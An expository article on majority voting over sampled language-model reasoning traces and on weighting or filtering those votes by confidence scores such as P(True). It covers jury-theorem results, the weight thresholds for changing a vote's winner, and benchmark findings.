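# Confidence-weighted and confidence-filtered voting over reasoning traces

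## Sampling many reasoning traces and taking a vote

A language model that reasons through a hard question in writing often reaches different answers on different attempts. Each attempt, with its written reasoning and final answer, is called a reasoning trace. Majority voting samples many traces for the same question and outputs the most common final answer. Every trace gets one vote, even if its reasoning goes wrong early on.

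Confidence weighting and confidence filtering are meant to make the vote more accurate without sampling more traces. Both use a trace score, a number that should be higher when the trace's answer is right. Confidence weighting counts every trace's vote in proportion to its score, while confidence filtering lets only the highest-scoring traces vote, for example the top 10%.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the plain vote in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They sampled 40 traces per question from each of four models and compared the vote with a single trace that took the most likely next word at every step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needed no training and no second model, but it takes a lot of computation,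 which is a large part of why people want better ways to count the votes. In an example from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raising a small model's accuracy from 68% to 82% took 511 extra traces per question.

### How one model produces different traces

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. After "3 + 4 =", nearly all the probability is on "7", so the distribution is peaked. When the model starts a new approach to a problem, several tokens may be about equally likely, and the distribution is flatter.

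A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An early pick changes every distribution that comes after it, so two traces for the same question can drift into quite different arguments. The probability of a whole trace of K tokens is the product of the single steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_K \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

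This product is tiny for a trace of several thousand tokens, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

A few settings control how random the token choices are. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.6, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at about 91% and 9%. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Fu and colleagues run the Qwen3 models at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at temperature 1.0 with top-k 40. These settings matter for voting because traces that are nearly identical add no new information to the vote.

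### Counting the answers

The prompt normally asks the model to put its final answer inside a box, a typesetting command that a program can find easily. The program reads the contents and brings equivalent forms together, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. It then returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the answer of trace i and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Strictly speaking this is a plurality vote, because the winner needs more votes than any rival and may fall well short of half. A trace without a readable answer casts no vote. Such traces are rare: Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found them in 0.25% of the initial traces from five models.

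Here is a small vote to count by hand. Five people sit at a round table, two of them refuse to sit next to each other, and seatings that differ only by a rotation count as one. How many seatings are there? Without the quarrel there are 24. In 12 of those the two sit together, which leaves 12. Suppose a model produces ten traces, and then, in a second scenario, ten others:

| Answer | Where it comes from | First scenario | Second scenario |
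|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | correct | 4 | 4 |
| 72 | treats the table as a row of chairs | 2 | 5 |
| 24 | ignores the quarrel | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | subtracts 6 where it should subtract 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | counts mirror images as one seating | 1 | 0 |
| 48 | counts the row seatings with the pair together | 1 | 0 |

In both scenarios, four in ten traces are right, so pass@1, the average accuracy of a single sampled trace, is 40%. But the vote returns 12 in the first scenario and 72 in the second.

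In the first scenario, six traces are wrong, but they give five different answers, so no wrong answer gets enough votes to win. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that this is the usual case, with different correct arguments reaching the same answer and faulty ones tending to reach different answers. In the second scenario, one wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one, and sampling more traces makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If the proportions in the table are the model's true long-run proportions, a vote over thousands of traces is right almost every time in the first scenario and almost never in the second.

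In any real test set, voting raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, and a benchmark average mixes the two. Iwase and colleagues found that a majority vote over many traces raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy over pass@1 from 33.8% to 50.0% on a set of olympiad-level science questions, and from 58.9% to 76.0% on a hard mathematics competition. The first gain doesn't prove that the vote often picked a correct answer that only a minority of traces gave, because a question on which 60% of traces are right also gains 40 points from voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that, for two small models on graduate-level science, more questions lost accuracy from voting than gained it.

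The answer format also affects how the votes spread. On a question with four options, the winner gets at least a quarter of the votes, and there are only three possible wrong answers. Wrong votes can spread over far more answers when the question is open-ended.

### What a score has to get right

A trace score can be good in more than one sense, and the senses come apart in practice.

A model is well calibrated on a batch of answers if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is well calibrated if it attaches 80% confidence to each answer in a large batch and 80% of them are correct. Calibration helps someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it does little to improve a vote. If 70% of the traces for a question are right and every trace gets a score of 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the weights are all equal, so the weighted vote gives the same result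 as a majority vote.

Confidence-based voting needs a score that ranks correct traces above wrong ones. The standard measure of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct traces score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means wrong traces tend to score higher than correct ones.

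A score's AUROC depends greatly on which traces are paired. If a researcher pools traces from all questions, a score can reach a high AUROC just by being high on easy questions and low on hard ones. This doesn't help voting, which only compares traces of the same question. Iwase and colleagues therefore compute AUROC separately for each question and average the results. This average measures within-question discrimination, which is the relevant evidence for any claim that a score will improve voting.

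However good a confidence score is, its gain over the majority vote is limited by the headroom, which is the accuracy that a better voting rule could still gain on the same traces. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used 16 traces per question on the trivia set TriviaQA. The majority vote reached 78.59% accuracy, and an oracle, a selector with access to the answer key, reached 87.19%, so the headroom was 8.6 points. Confidence weighting reached 79.05%, a gain of about half a point.

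Oracle figures somewhat overstate how much a confidence score could improve the vote. With dozens of traces on a four-option question, the right letter will often turn up at least once by luck, and a confidence score can't be expected to single out a lucky guess. Weighting also can't change whether the vote is right when a question's traces are all right or all wrong. This was the case for 27 of the 100 science questions that Iwase and colleagues gave to GPT-OSS-120B, with 128 traces per question. The other 73 drew both right and wrong answers.

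Definitions of headroom vary. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures it as the full gap between single-trace accuracy and 100%. This gap is larger because it includes questions that the model never gets right.

### Where the scores come from

Trace scores fall into three families. The first uses the token probabilities the model computed while writing the trace. The second uses the model's rating of its finished answer. The third uses probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally for each token.

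These requirements are why the experiments rely heavily on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hidden states are available only to someone who runs the model. Paid services sometimes provide token probabilities, but Iwase and colleagues point out that many commercial systems hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Open weights don't solve the problem for researchers who can't run the model themselves. Bahuguna, working on a small budget, tried to include three open-weight reasoning models through a hosted service and had to drop all three.

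### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few tests with short answers that a program can grade. Three of them are the annual mathematics competitions AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination), HMMT (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) and BRUMO (the Brown University Math Olympiad). *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from these competitions because new problems appear every year, after existing models have finished training. Models may have seen older problems in training, and *MathArena* found strong signs that this had happened with AIME 2024.

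MATH-500 is a larger, easier set of mathematics problems. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI introduced FrontierScience-Olympiad in *FrontierScience*. It covers the same three sciences with short free-form answers, and its questions come from former olympiad medallists and national team coaches.

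| Test set | Questions | Form of answer | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 a year | integer from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| HMMT (February) | 30 in 2025, 33 in 2026 | number or expression | 3.3 or 3.0 points |
| BRUMO | 30 in 2025 | number or expression | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | open-ended | 0.2 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | one of four options | 0.5 points |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | number, expression or short text | 1 point |

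A gain of three points on a 30-problem AIME set amounts to about one more problem solved. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of an accuracy p over N answers as p(1 − p)/N. A vote leaves one answer per problem, so an accuracy of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. Comparing two voting rules on the same traces removes some of this noise, because both are tested on the same easy and hard problems, but the sample is still only 30 problems.

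Published results often look more precise than a single pass over 30 problems allows. Every score from one pass is a multiple of about 3.3 percentage points, so researchers get an accuracy such as 82.3% by repeating the vote many times with fresh draws of traces and averaging the outcomes. Fu and colleagues repeat it 64 times. This gives a precise estimate of the method's accuracy on those 30 problems, but very little information about its accuracy on other problems. Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars cover only the random draws from a fixed pool of traces, and leave out variation from the choice of questions and the generation of the pool.

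The experiments mostly use open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and these voting schemes are largely untested on the strongest current systems. Some of the test sets would be of little use for testing those systems, because a model that solves nearly every AIME problem on its first attempt leaves a weighted vote almost nothing to improve. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), frontier models had saturated the easier final-answer competitions by May 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Much smaller models are already close to the ceiling on MATH-500, where the four reasoning models in Althoubi's study score between 94.8% and 96.4% with a single trace.

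## When weighting or filtering can change the winner of a vote

A weighted vote counts the same answers as a majority vote, so trace scores matter only on questions where they change which answer wins. Whether they do depends on how the traces divide among the answers and how much more weight correct traces carry than wrong ones.

### The weight-ratio threshold

Take a question with one correct and one wrong answer, and suppose a share p of the model's traces are correct. Let $\bar w_C$ be the mean weight of the correct traces and $\bar w_W$ the mean weight of the wrong ones. Over a large number N of traces, the correct answer collects a total weight of about $Np\,\bar w_C$ and the wrong answer about $N(1-p)\,\bar w_W$. The correct answer therefore wins if

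$$p\,\bar w_C > (1-p)\,\bar w_W$$

Dividing both sides by $\bar w_W$ and solving for p gives

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{\bar w_C}{\bar w_W}$$

In a majority vote every weight is 1, so R is 1 and the correct answer needs more than half of the traces. Other ratios move the threshold:

| Weight ratio R | Correct answer wins if p exceeds | Difference from a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.556 | loses questions with p between 0.5 and 0.556 |
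| 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 1.05 | 0.488 | wins questions with p between 0.488 and 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | wins questions with p between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 | wins questions with p between 0.333 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.167 | wins questions with p between 0.167 and 0.5 |

A ratio of 1.05 rarely changes the winner, because few questions have a p in such a narrow band. A ratio below 1 makes the vote worse. Iwase and colleagues prove a threshold of the same form for a score they compute by regenerating part of each trace.

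The threshold applies to votes over a great many traces. With few traces, a good score can also help on questions that a majority vote would get right with more traces. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that picks the correct one of two answers 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 traces to be right 90% of the time. If every correct trace counted double, fewer than 10 would be enough, because the correct answer would win with just over a third of the traces.

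With more than two answers, the correct answer only has to beat its strongest rival. If $n_C$ traces are correct and $n_W$ give the leading wrong answer, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\bar w_C}{\bar w_W} > \frac{n_W}{n_C}$$

where $\bar w_W$ is now the mean weight of the traces with that particular wrong answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe two answers as the worst case, because every wrong vote then goes to the same place.

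### One hundred traces, weighted and filtered

Suppose a model produces 100 traces for an open-ended question. Forty are correct, 45 give the same wrong answer, and 15 are spread across other answers. The wrong answer wins the majority vote. For the correct answer to beat it in a weighted vote, the mean weight of the correct traces must be more than 45/40 = 1.125 times the mean weight of the 45 wrong ones.

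If the trace scores average 17 for the correct traces and 16 for those with the leading wrong answer, the correct traces score higher, but the ratio is only about 1.06. The wrong answer still wins, by 45 × 16 = 720 to 40 × 17 = 680.

The same scores can pick the correct or the wrong answer depending on how a researcher turns them into weights. Subtracting 15 from every score keeps the traces in the same order but changes the totals to 80 for the correct answer and 45 for the wrong one. (A trace that scored below 15 would then count against its own answer.) Another way to stretch the differences, used by Taubenfeld and colleagues, is to weight each trace by $e^{c/T}$, where c is its score and T is a temperature unrelated to the one used in sampling. At a very high T, all weights are nearly equal and the result is a majority vote, while at a very low T the single highest-scoring trace decides.

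Confidence filtering fits the same formula. Every trace has a weight of 1 or 0, so the mean weight of a group is the share of it that survives the cut. Suppose a top-10% filter keeps 20% of the correct traces and 4% of those with the leading wrong answer. On average that leaves 8 correct votes against 1.8, which is a weight ratio of 5, and the correct answer wins easily. (The remaining 0.2 of a place goes to the scattered traces.)

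Weighting by a set of scores can fail even when filtering by the same scores succeeds. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.1, one centred on 17 and the other on 16, a cutoff of about 17.9 keeps 20% of the first group and 4% of the second. That is a fivefold difference, although the group averages differ by 6%.

If the survival rates are reversed, so that 4% of the correct traces and 20% of the leading wrong ones pass the filter, the filtered vote is 1.6 to 9. The majority vote already got this question wrong, so only the margin changes. The harm comes on questions that the majority vote gets right. For example, if 125 of 200 traces are correct and the other 75 share the same wrong answer, a top-10% filter with the reversed rates keeps 5 correct traces and 15 wrong ones, and the wrong answer wins.

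Filtering can also lower accuracy by discarding votes, even when the score is pure noise. Noisy weights mostly average out over 100 traces, but a filter that keeps 10 at random discards 90 votes. On a two-answer question where traces are correct 60% of the time, a vote of 100 traces is right about 98% of the time and a vote of 10 about 73%, with ties broken by a coin toss. A strict filter therefore needs a score good enough to make up for the lost votes.

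### The best weights according to jury theory

Mathematicians and economists have long studied voting by people of unequal ability, and the basic result goes back to Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem applies when voters judge a two-way question independently and each is right with the same probability p. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half.

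Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked what rule a group should use when its members share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, cite them for the proof that the best rule is a weighted vote in which voter i, who is right with probability $p_i$, has the weight

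$$w_i \propto \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely. A vote for answer A from someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely if A is correct as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that A is correct by nine. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the voters are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights.

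Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five whose members are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two best members gives the right answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a plain majority vote and 92.7% for a vote using the log-odds weights. These weights give each strong voter about 5.4 times the weight of a weak one, so the two strong voters decide the result when they agree, and the majority of the three weak voters decides it when they don't.

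If each vote were weighted by the voter's probability of being right, the two strong voters would have a total weight of 1.8, and so would the three weak ones. The vote would be tied, although the optimal rule picks the strong pair's answer. Confidence weighting counts votes in proportion to a score, so even if that score were a perfect estimate of each trace's chance of being right, the method would treat the traces too equally on a two-answer question.

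Many different weights lead to the same decisions, because the result depends only on which combinations of voters can outweigh the rest. In a group with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third voter's optimal weight is large enough to always overrule the other two. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, the optimal rule becomes a plain majority vote, even though the weights are still unequal.

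For more than two answers, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the weights to

$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where K is the number of possible answers. Their result relies on each wrong answer being equally likely, which they arrange by shuffling the answer labels at random. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses the same formula for groups of language models and points out that the number of rival answers adds the same constant, $\log(K-1)$, to every voter's weight. The constant pulls the result towards an unweighted vote. With 1,000 possible answers, as on AIME, a voter who is right 90% of the time would deserve only about 1.25 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. The reason is that two voters who err at random would hardly ever hit on the same wrong number out of 999, so almost any agreement is strong evidence. Real traces often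 make the same mistake, and then the formula gives too much credit to agreement.

Ai and colleagues also show that if all voters are equally accurate, their optimal weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best possible rule. This applies directly to repeated samples from one model, so knowing the model's accuracy doesn't improve the vote. A trace score can improve on the majority vote only if it helps identify which traces for a question are more likely to be right.

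### Why traces from one model strain the assumptions

The log-odds rule multiplies the voters' odds, which is valid only if their votes are independent given the correct answer. If one voter always copies another, the rule counts the same evidence twice.

Traces sampled separately from one model are independent on any one question if the model, prompt and settings are fixed, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. But the jury theorem also needs p, the chance that a trace is right, to be above one half, and on a hard question it may not be. The vote count doesn't show whether it is, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60 or the 40 are right. Only further information about the traces could distinguish the two cases.

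Averaged over many questions, the model may well be right more than half the time, but its traces are then not independent, because if one is wrong, the question is probably hard and the others are probably wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a basic tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Voters are plausibly independent only after fixing everything that influences all of them, but plausibly competent only on average over easy and misleading cases.

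*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. A model given the same prompt tends to repeat its systematic mistakes, whatever the random seed. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and the limit is 3.3 however many attempts are added. The formula summarizes a whole test set, so a majority vote can do much better or worse than that on a single question.

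Average accuracy can hide much of this. If a model is right with probability 0.7 on every two-answer question, 14 traces give a correct majority about 94% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues compare this with a set in which that probability is 0.51 for half the questions and 0.89 for the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the majority vote is right only about 76% of the time, because voting has little room to improve accuracy on the easy questions and barely improves it on the hard ones.

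Shapley and Grofman have a result for dependent voters who are interchangeable, as the traces of one model are before anyone scores them. Following the majority is the best rule if, at every possible split of the votes, the larger side is right more often than the smaller one. So a majority vote can be the best available rule over a whole test set and still be reliably wrong on particular questions, which can't be identified without scores.

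They also suggest grouping voters who tend to err together into a bloc and giving the bloc one weight. This would be useful for traces that share a mistake. But a program can't determine from 45 matching answers alone whether they come from one shared error or from 45 sound arguments, and weighting the traces individually doesn't solve this problem.

### Voters who may abstain

Confidence filtering resembles an election in which unsure voters abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for this kind of election. Each voter has a fixed but unknown accuracy and learns about it from practice questions with feedback. Before the final question, each voter computes the probability that its accuracy is above one half, and votes only if that probability exceeds a set threshold, called the gate.

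Karge derives a lower bound on the group's chance of being right. He also proves that this chance approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that the average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin and the gate leaves every competent voter some minimum chance of voting. In his simulations, half the voters are right 35% of the time and the other half 75%. Groups with a moderate gate did better than groups in which everyone voted, but a very strict gate made the results worse because even the stronger voters rarely passed it. With 50 such voters, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time if a gate removed exactly the weaker half, compared with about 78% if everyone voted.

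This result supports filtering, but also the worry about removing too many votes. It doesn't apply to reasoning traces without further assumptions. The gain comes from differences in ability between voters, and each voter learns its ability from a track record. A trace is written once, so it has no track record, and all traces for a question come from the same model. A trace's score would therefore have to reflect something about that particular attempt, such as a calculation error. The theorem also assumes independent votes. Karge leaves correlated votes, and tests with several reasoning paths from one model, to future work.

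### Comparing traces of the same question

Taubenfeld and colleagues give within-question discrimination (WQD) a formula of its own. It is the share of correct–wrong pairs from the same question in which the correct trace has the higher score:

$$\mathrm{WQD}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\;\sum_{r\in R_q^{+}}\;\sum_{r'\in R_q^{-}}\mathbf{1}[c(r)>c(r')], \qquad M=\sum_q |R_q^{+}|\,|R_q^{-}|$$

$R_q^{+}$ and $R_q^{-}$ are the correct and wrong traces for question q, c is the trace score, and M is the total number of pairs. A question with only correct or only wrong traces contributes no pairs.

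The measure is close to the per-question AUROC that Iwase and colleagues average, but it gives more weight to evenly split questions. With 30 traces, a question that splits 15–15 contributes 225 pairs and one that splits 29–1 contributes 29, whereas both count equally in Iwase and colleagues' average. The measure also gives no credit for a tied pair, while AUROC gives half.

Taubenfeld and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how far WQD can differ from calibration and pooled AUROC. A model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and it gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.95 when 100 traces from an easy question are pooled with 100 from a hard one. But its WQD is zero because all traces for the same question have the same score, so weighting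 doesn't change the vote. In the paper's experiments, the best-calibrated of four scores helped voting least.

A badly calibrated score can still be very useful. Suppose every correct trace scores 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01. These numbers are very poor estimates of the chance that a trace is right, but weighting by them makes each correct trace count twice as much as a wrong one. This lowers the share of correct traces needed to guarantee that the right answer wins from just over one half to just over one third.

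High within-question discrimination (WQD) still doesn't guarantee a better vote. It depends only on the order of the scores, while a weighted vote also depends on the distances between them. If every correct trace in the earlier example of 100 traces scores 17 and every wrong one scores 16, all pairs are in the right order and WQD is 100%, but the correct answer still loses the weighted vote by 720 to 680. A top-10% filter would keep ten traces, all correct, so the correct answer would win.

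A filter can also fail where weighting succeeds, because it counts only the traces with the highest scores. Suppose all 40 correct traces score 0.6. Of the 45 traces with the leading wrong answer, ten score 0.9 and the other 35 score 0.3, as do the 15 traces scattered across other wrong answers. WQD is 83%. Confidence weighting gives the correct answer 24 points and the leading wrong answer 19.5, so it corrects the majority vote's mistake. The top-10% filter keeps only the ten traces that score 0.9, so the leading wrong answer gets every vote.

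## Weighting by sequence probability and by the model's own judgement

The trace score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities the model has already assigned to the trace's tokens. This product then weights the trace's vote. Wang and colleagues tried this in the 2022 paper that introduced majority voting, and it didn't help. Three years later, Taubenfeld and colleagues got a small gain in accuracy and a larger reduction in the number of traces needed. They did best when they asked the model afterwards whether its answer was right and increased the differences between the resulting scores.

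### Sequence probability in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the weight. One is the raw probability of the whole trace. The other corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities of its K tokens before converting back:

$$w_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long trace no longer scores lower just for being long.

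Length normalization changes the weights greatly. Suppose two traces of 100 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.25. Their normalized weights are 0.82 and 0.78, a ratio of 1.05. Their raw probabilities are $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-25}$, so the first trace gets 148 times the weight of the second. If both traces average −0.20 but one has 120 tokens, the shorter one gets 55 times the raw weight. One or two traces, often short ones, therefore determine the result of a vote with raw weights.

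The comparison used Google's PaLM-540B, with 40 traces per question. GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, AQuA has multiple-choice algebra, and the last two columns cover common sense and school science. "Greedy" is the paper's single-trace baseline. Wang and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Rule | GSM8K | MultiArith | AQuA | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
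|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one trace | 56.5 | 94.7 | 35.8 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 85.2 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 48.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| Weighted, normalized | 74.1 | 99.3 | 48.0 | 86.8 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
| Weighted, raw probability | 59.9 | 92.2 | 38.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 83.5 |

Normalized weights changed the result by at most 0.3 points. On GSM8K, raw weights removed most of the benefit of voting, and on four of the six sets they did worse than the single greedy trace.

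Wang and colleagues also divided each answer's total weight by the number of traces that gave it. This removes the effect of the vote count, so an answer that appears once with a high score can beat one that appears 30 times. With normalized weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%. They also tried returning the answer of the most probable trace, using an early version of GPT-3. Its accuracy improved with more samples, but much less than voting's did.

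They attribute the missing gain to the normalized probabilities of different traces being very close together, which makes the weighted vote almost a plain count. They add that the model is poorly calibrated and can't distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions. These are separate problems. If the correct traces still scored slightly higher, a researcher could recover that information by stretching the scale, but no rescaling would help if the scores put the traces in a random order.

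An average over every token probably gives a weak signal, because it mostly measures how predictable the prose is. Bahuguna examined a related quantity, the entropy of the token distributions, which is higher when the distribution is flatter. In traces of about 600 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, the average entropy over the whole trace was within 0.0005 nats (units of natural logarithm) of the average over the tokens outside the answer, but 0.1695 nats away from the entropy at the answer token.

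Looking only at the answer token doesn't solve this, because the preceding reasoning has already determined the answer. Among Qwen2.5-7B traces whose answer differed from the most common one for their question, the median margin in favor of the trace's own answer was still at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one.

### Asking the model about its finished answer

A researcher can instead show the model its finished trace and ask whether the answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced P(True), a method in which the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is correct. The method gave encouraging results on a range of tasks, and better ones when the model saw several of its own samples before judging one of them.

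Early attempts to use self-checks in voting were less encouraging. *SelfCheck* (2023) called asking the model directly whether its answer was correct "largely ineffective", because the model almost always said yes. Asking about each step separately gave only marginal gains. The paper therefore proposed a more elaborate check of each step and used the resulting scores to weight the votes.

A model that always answers "yes" may still put more probability on "yes" for some traces than for others. Taubenfeld and colleagues make use of this in Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), where they compare four trace scores:

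- **Response probability** is the length-normalized probability from the 2022 paper.
- **Verbal binary** is a rating of 0 or 1 that the model outputs after its answer.
- **Verbal 0–100** is the same kind of rating on a finer scale.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model puts on the token 1 when asked for the binary rating.

Verbal binary and P(True) come from the same prompt. If the probability of a 1 is 0.98 for one trace and 0.71 for another, the rating will usually be 1 for both, while P(True) keeps the difference. (Taubenfeld and colleagues replaced the original True/False format with 0/1 because "true" and "false" are themselves answers to some benchmark questions.)

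They appended the rating prompt only after the model had finished each trace, so the plain and weighted votes used exactly the same traces. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a less controlled comparison. It sampled 16 outputs per prompt from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Votes weighted by stated confidence beat a plain vote, and a scale from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. But the plain vote came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the change of prompt could explain part of the gain. The paper treats the result as an illustration and recommends validating such weights on the target task.

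### The softmax and its temperature

CISC turns the scores $c_1,\dots,c_m$ of a question's m traces into weights with a softmax:

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}, \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]\,\tilde c_i$$

The denominator is the same for every trace of a question, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The temperature T does, by moving the result between a majority vote (T very large) and the answer of the single highest-scoring trace (T near zero).

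Suppose two traces give answer A, with P(True) values of 0.90 and 0.85, and one trace gives answer B, with 0.99. At T = 1 the weights are almost equal, and A wins by nearly two to one. At T = 0.1 the single trace for B has about 60% of the total weight, so B wins. The winner changes at about T = 0.16.

The right T depends on the scale of the score. On the 0–100 scale with T = 1, a five-point difference multiplies a trace's weight by $e^5$, or about 148, which is the same problem that raw probabilities have. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that using verbal 0–100 scores with T = 1 lowered accuracy by 1.4% with 10 traces and by 2.6% with 30. P(True) values tend to lie close together, so separating them requires a low T.

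To choose T, they searched values from 0.0001 to 10,000 on a held-out tenth of the questions. They used one value for each combination of model and score across all four test sets.

### Traces saved and accuracy gained

The experiment used nine instruction-tuned open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, three each from Google's Gemma 2 family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Mistral. The test sets were GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 20 varied reasoning tasks from Big-Bench-Hard. Together they contain about 17,000 questions, so the results are much less subject to chance than results from 30 competition problems.

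Each model produced 30 traces per question. To estimate accuracy with a budget of, say, 10 traces, Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 500 random sets of 10 from those 30, held a vote in each, and averaged the results.

The table gives averages over all models and test sets, with CISC using 10 traces. The saving is based on how many traces a plain vote needs to match CISC's accuracy. The accuracy gain is CISC's relative improvement over a plain vote with the same number of traces, so a rise from 70% to 70.77% counts as 1.1%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy, after rescaling the scores to fit the data.

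| Score | Plain traces needed to match 10 | Saving | Relative accuracy gain | Within-question discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal binary | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 0.005 |
| Verbal 0–100 | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% | 56.1% | 0.046 |
| Response probability | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% | 59.0% | 0.090 |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% | 62.3% | 0.030 |

With P(True), 10 traces matched the accuracy of a plain vote with an average of 18.6, but accuracy rose by only about 1%. The saving is large despite the small gain because a plain vote's accuracy levels off as traces are added, so it needs many more traces to improve even slightly. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters on MATH, CISC with 8 traces beat a plain vote with 30. When even 30 plain traces weren't enough to match CISC, Taubenfeld and colleagues counted 31, so the average saving is somewhat understated.

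The 46% may matter a lot to someone who pays for every trace, but the 1.1% is the relevant number for someone who can afford many traces and wants the best possible answer.

The average gain over about 150,000 model–question combinations was small but statistically significant, at 1.03% (95% interval 0.96% to 1.10%). The interval is probably a little too narrow because it was calculated as if nine models' results on the same question were independent.

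### Better ranking, worse calibration

Verbal binary was the best calibrated of the four scores but helped the vote least. P(True) distinguished correct from wrong traces of the same question much better, and it helped most. The four scores rank in the same order by within-question discrimination as by number of traces saved, although four is a small number to base a rule on. Response probability and verbal 0–100 differ by about three points in discrimination and save almost the same number of traces.

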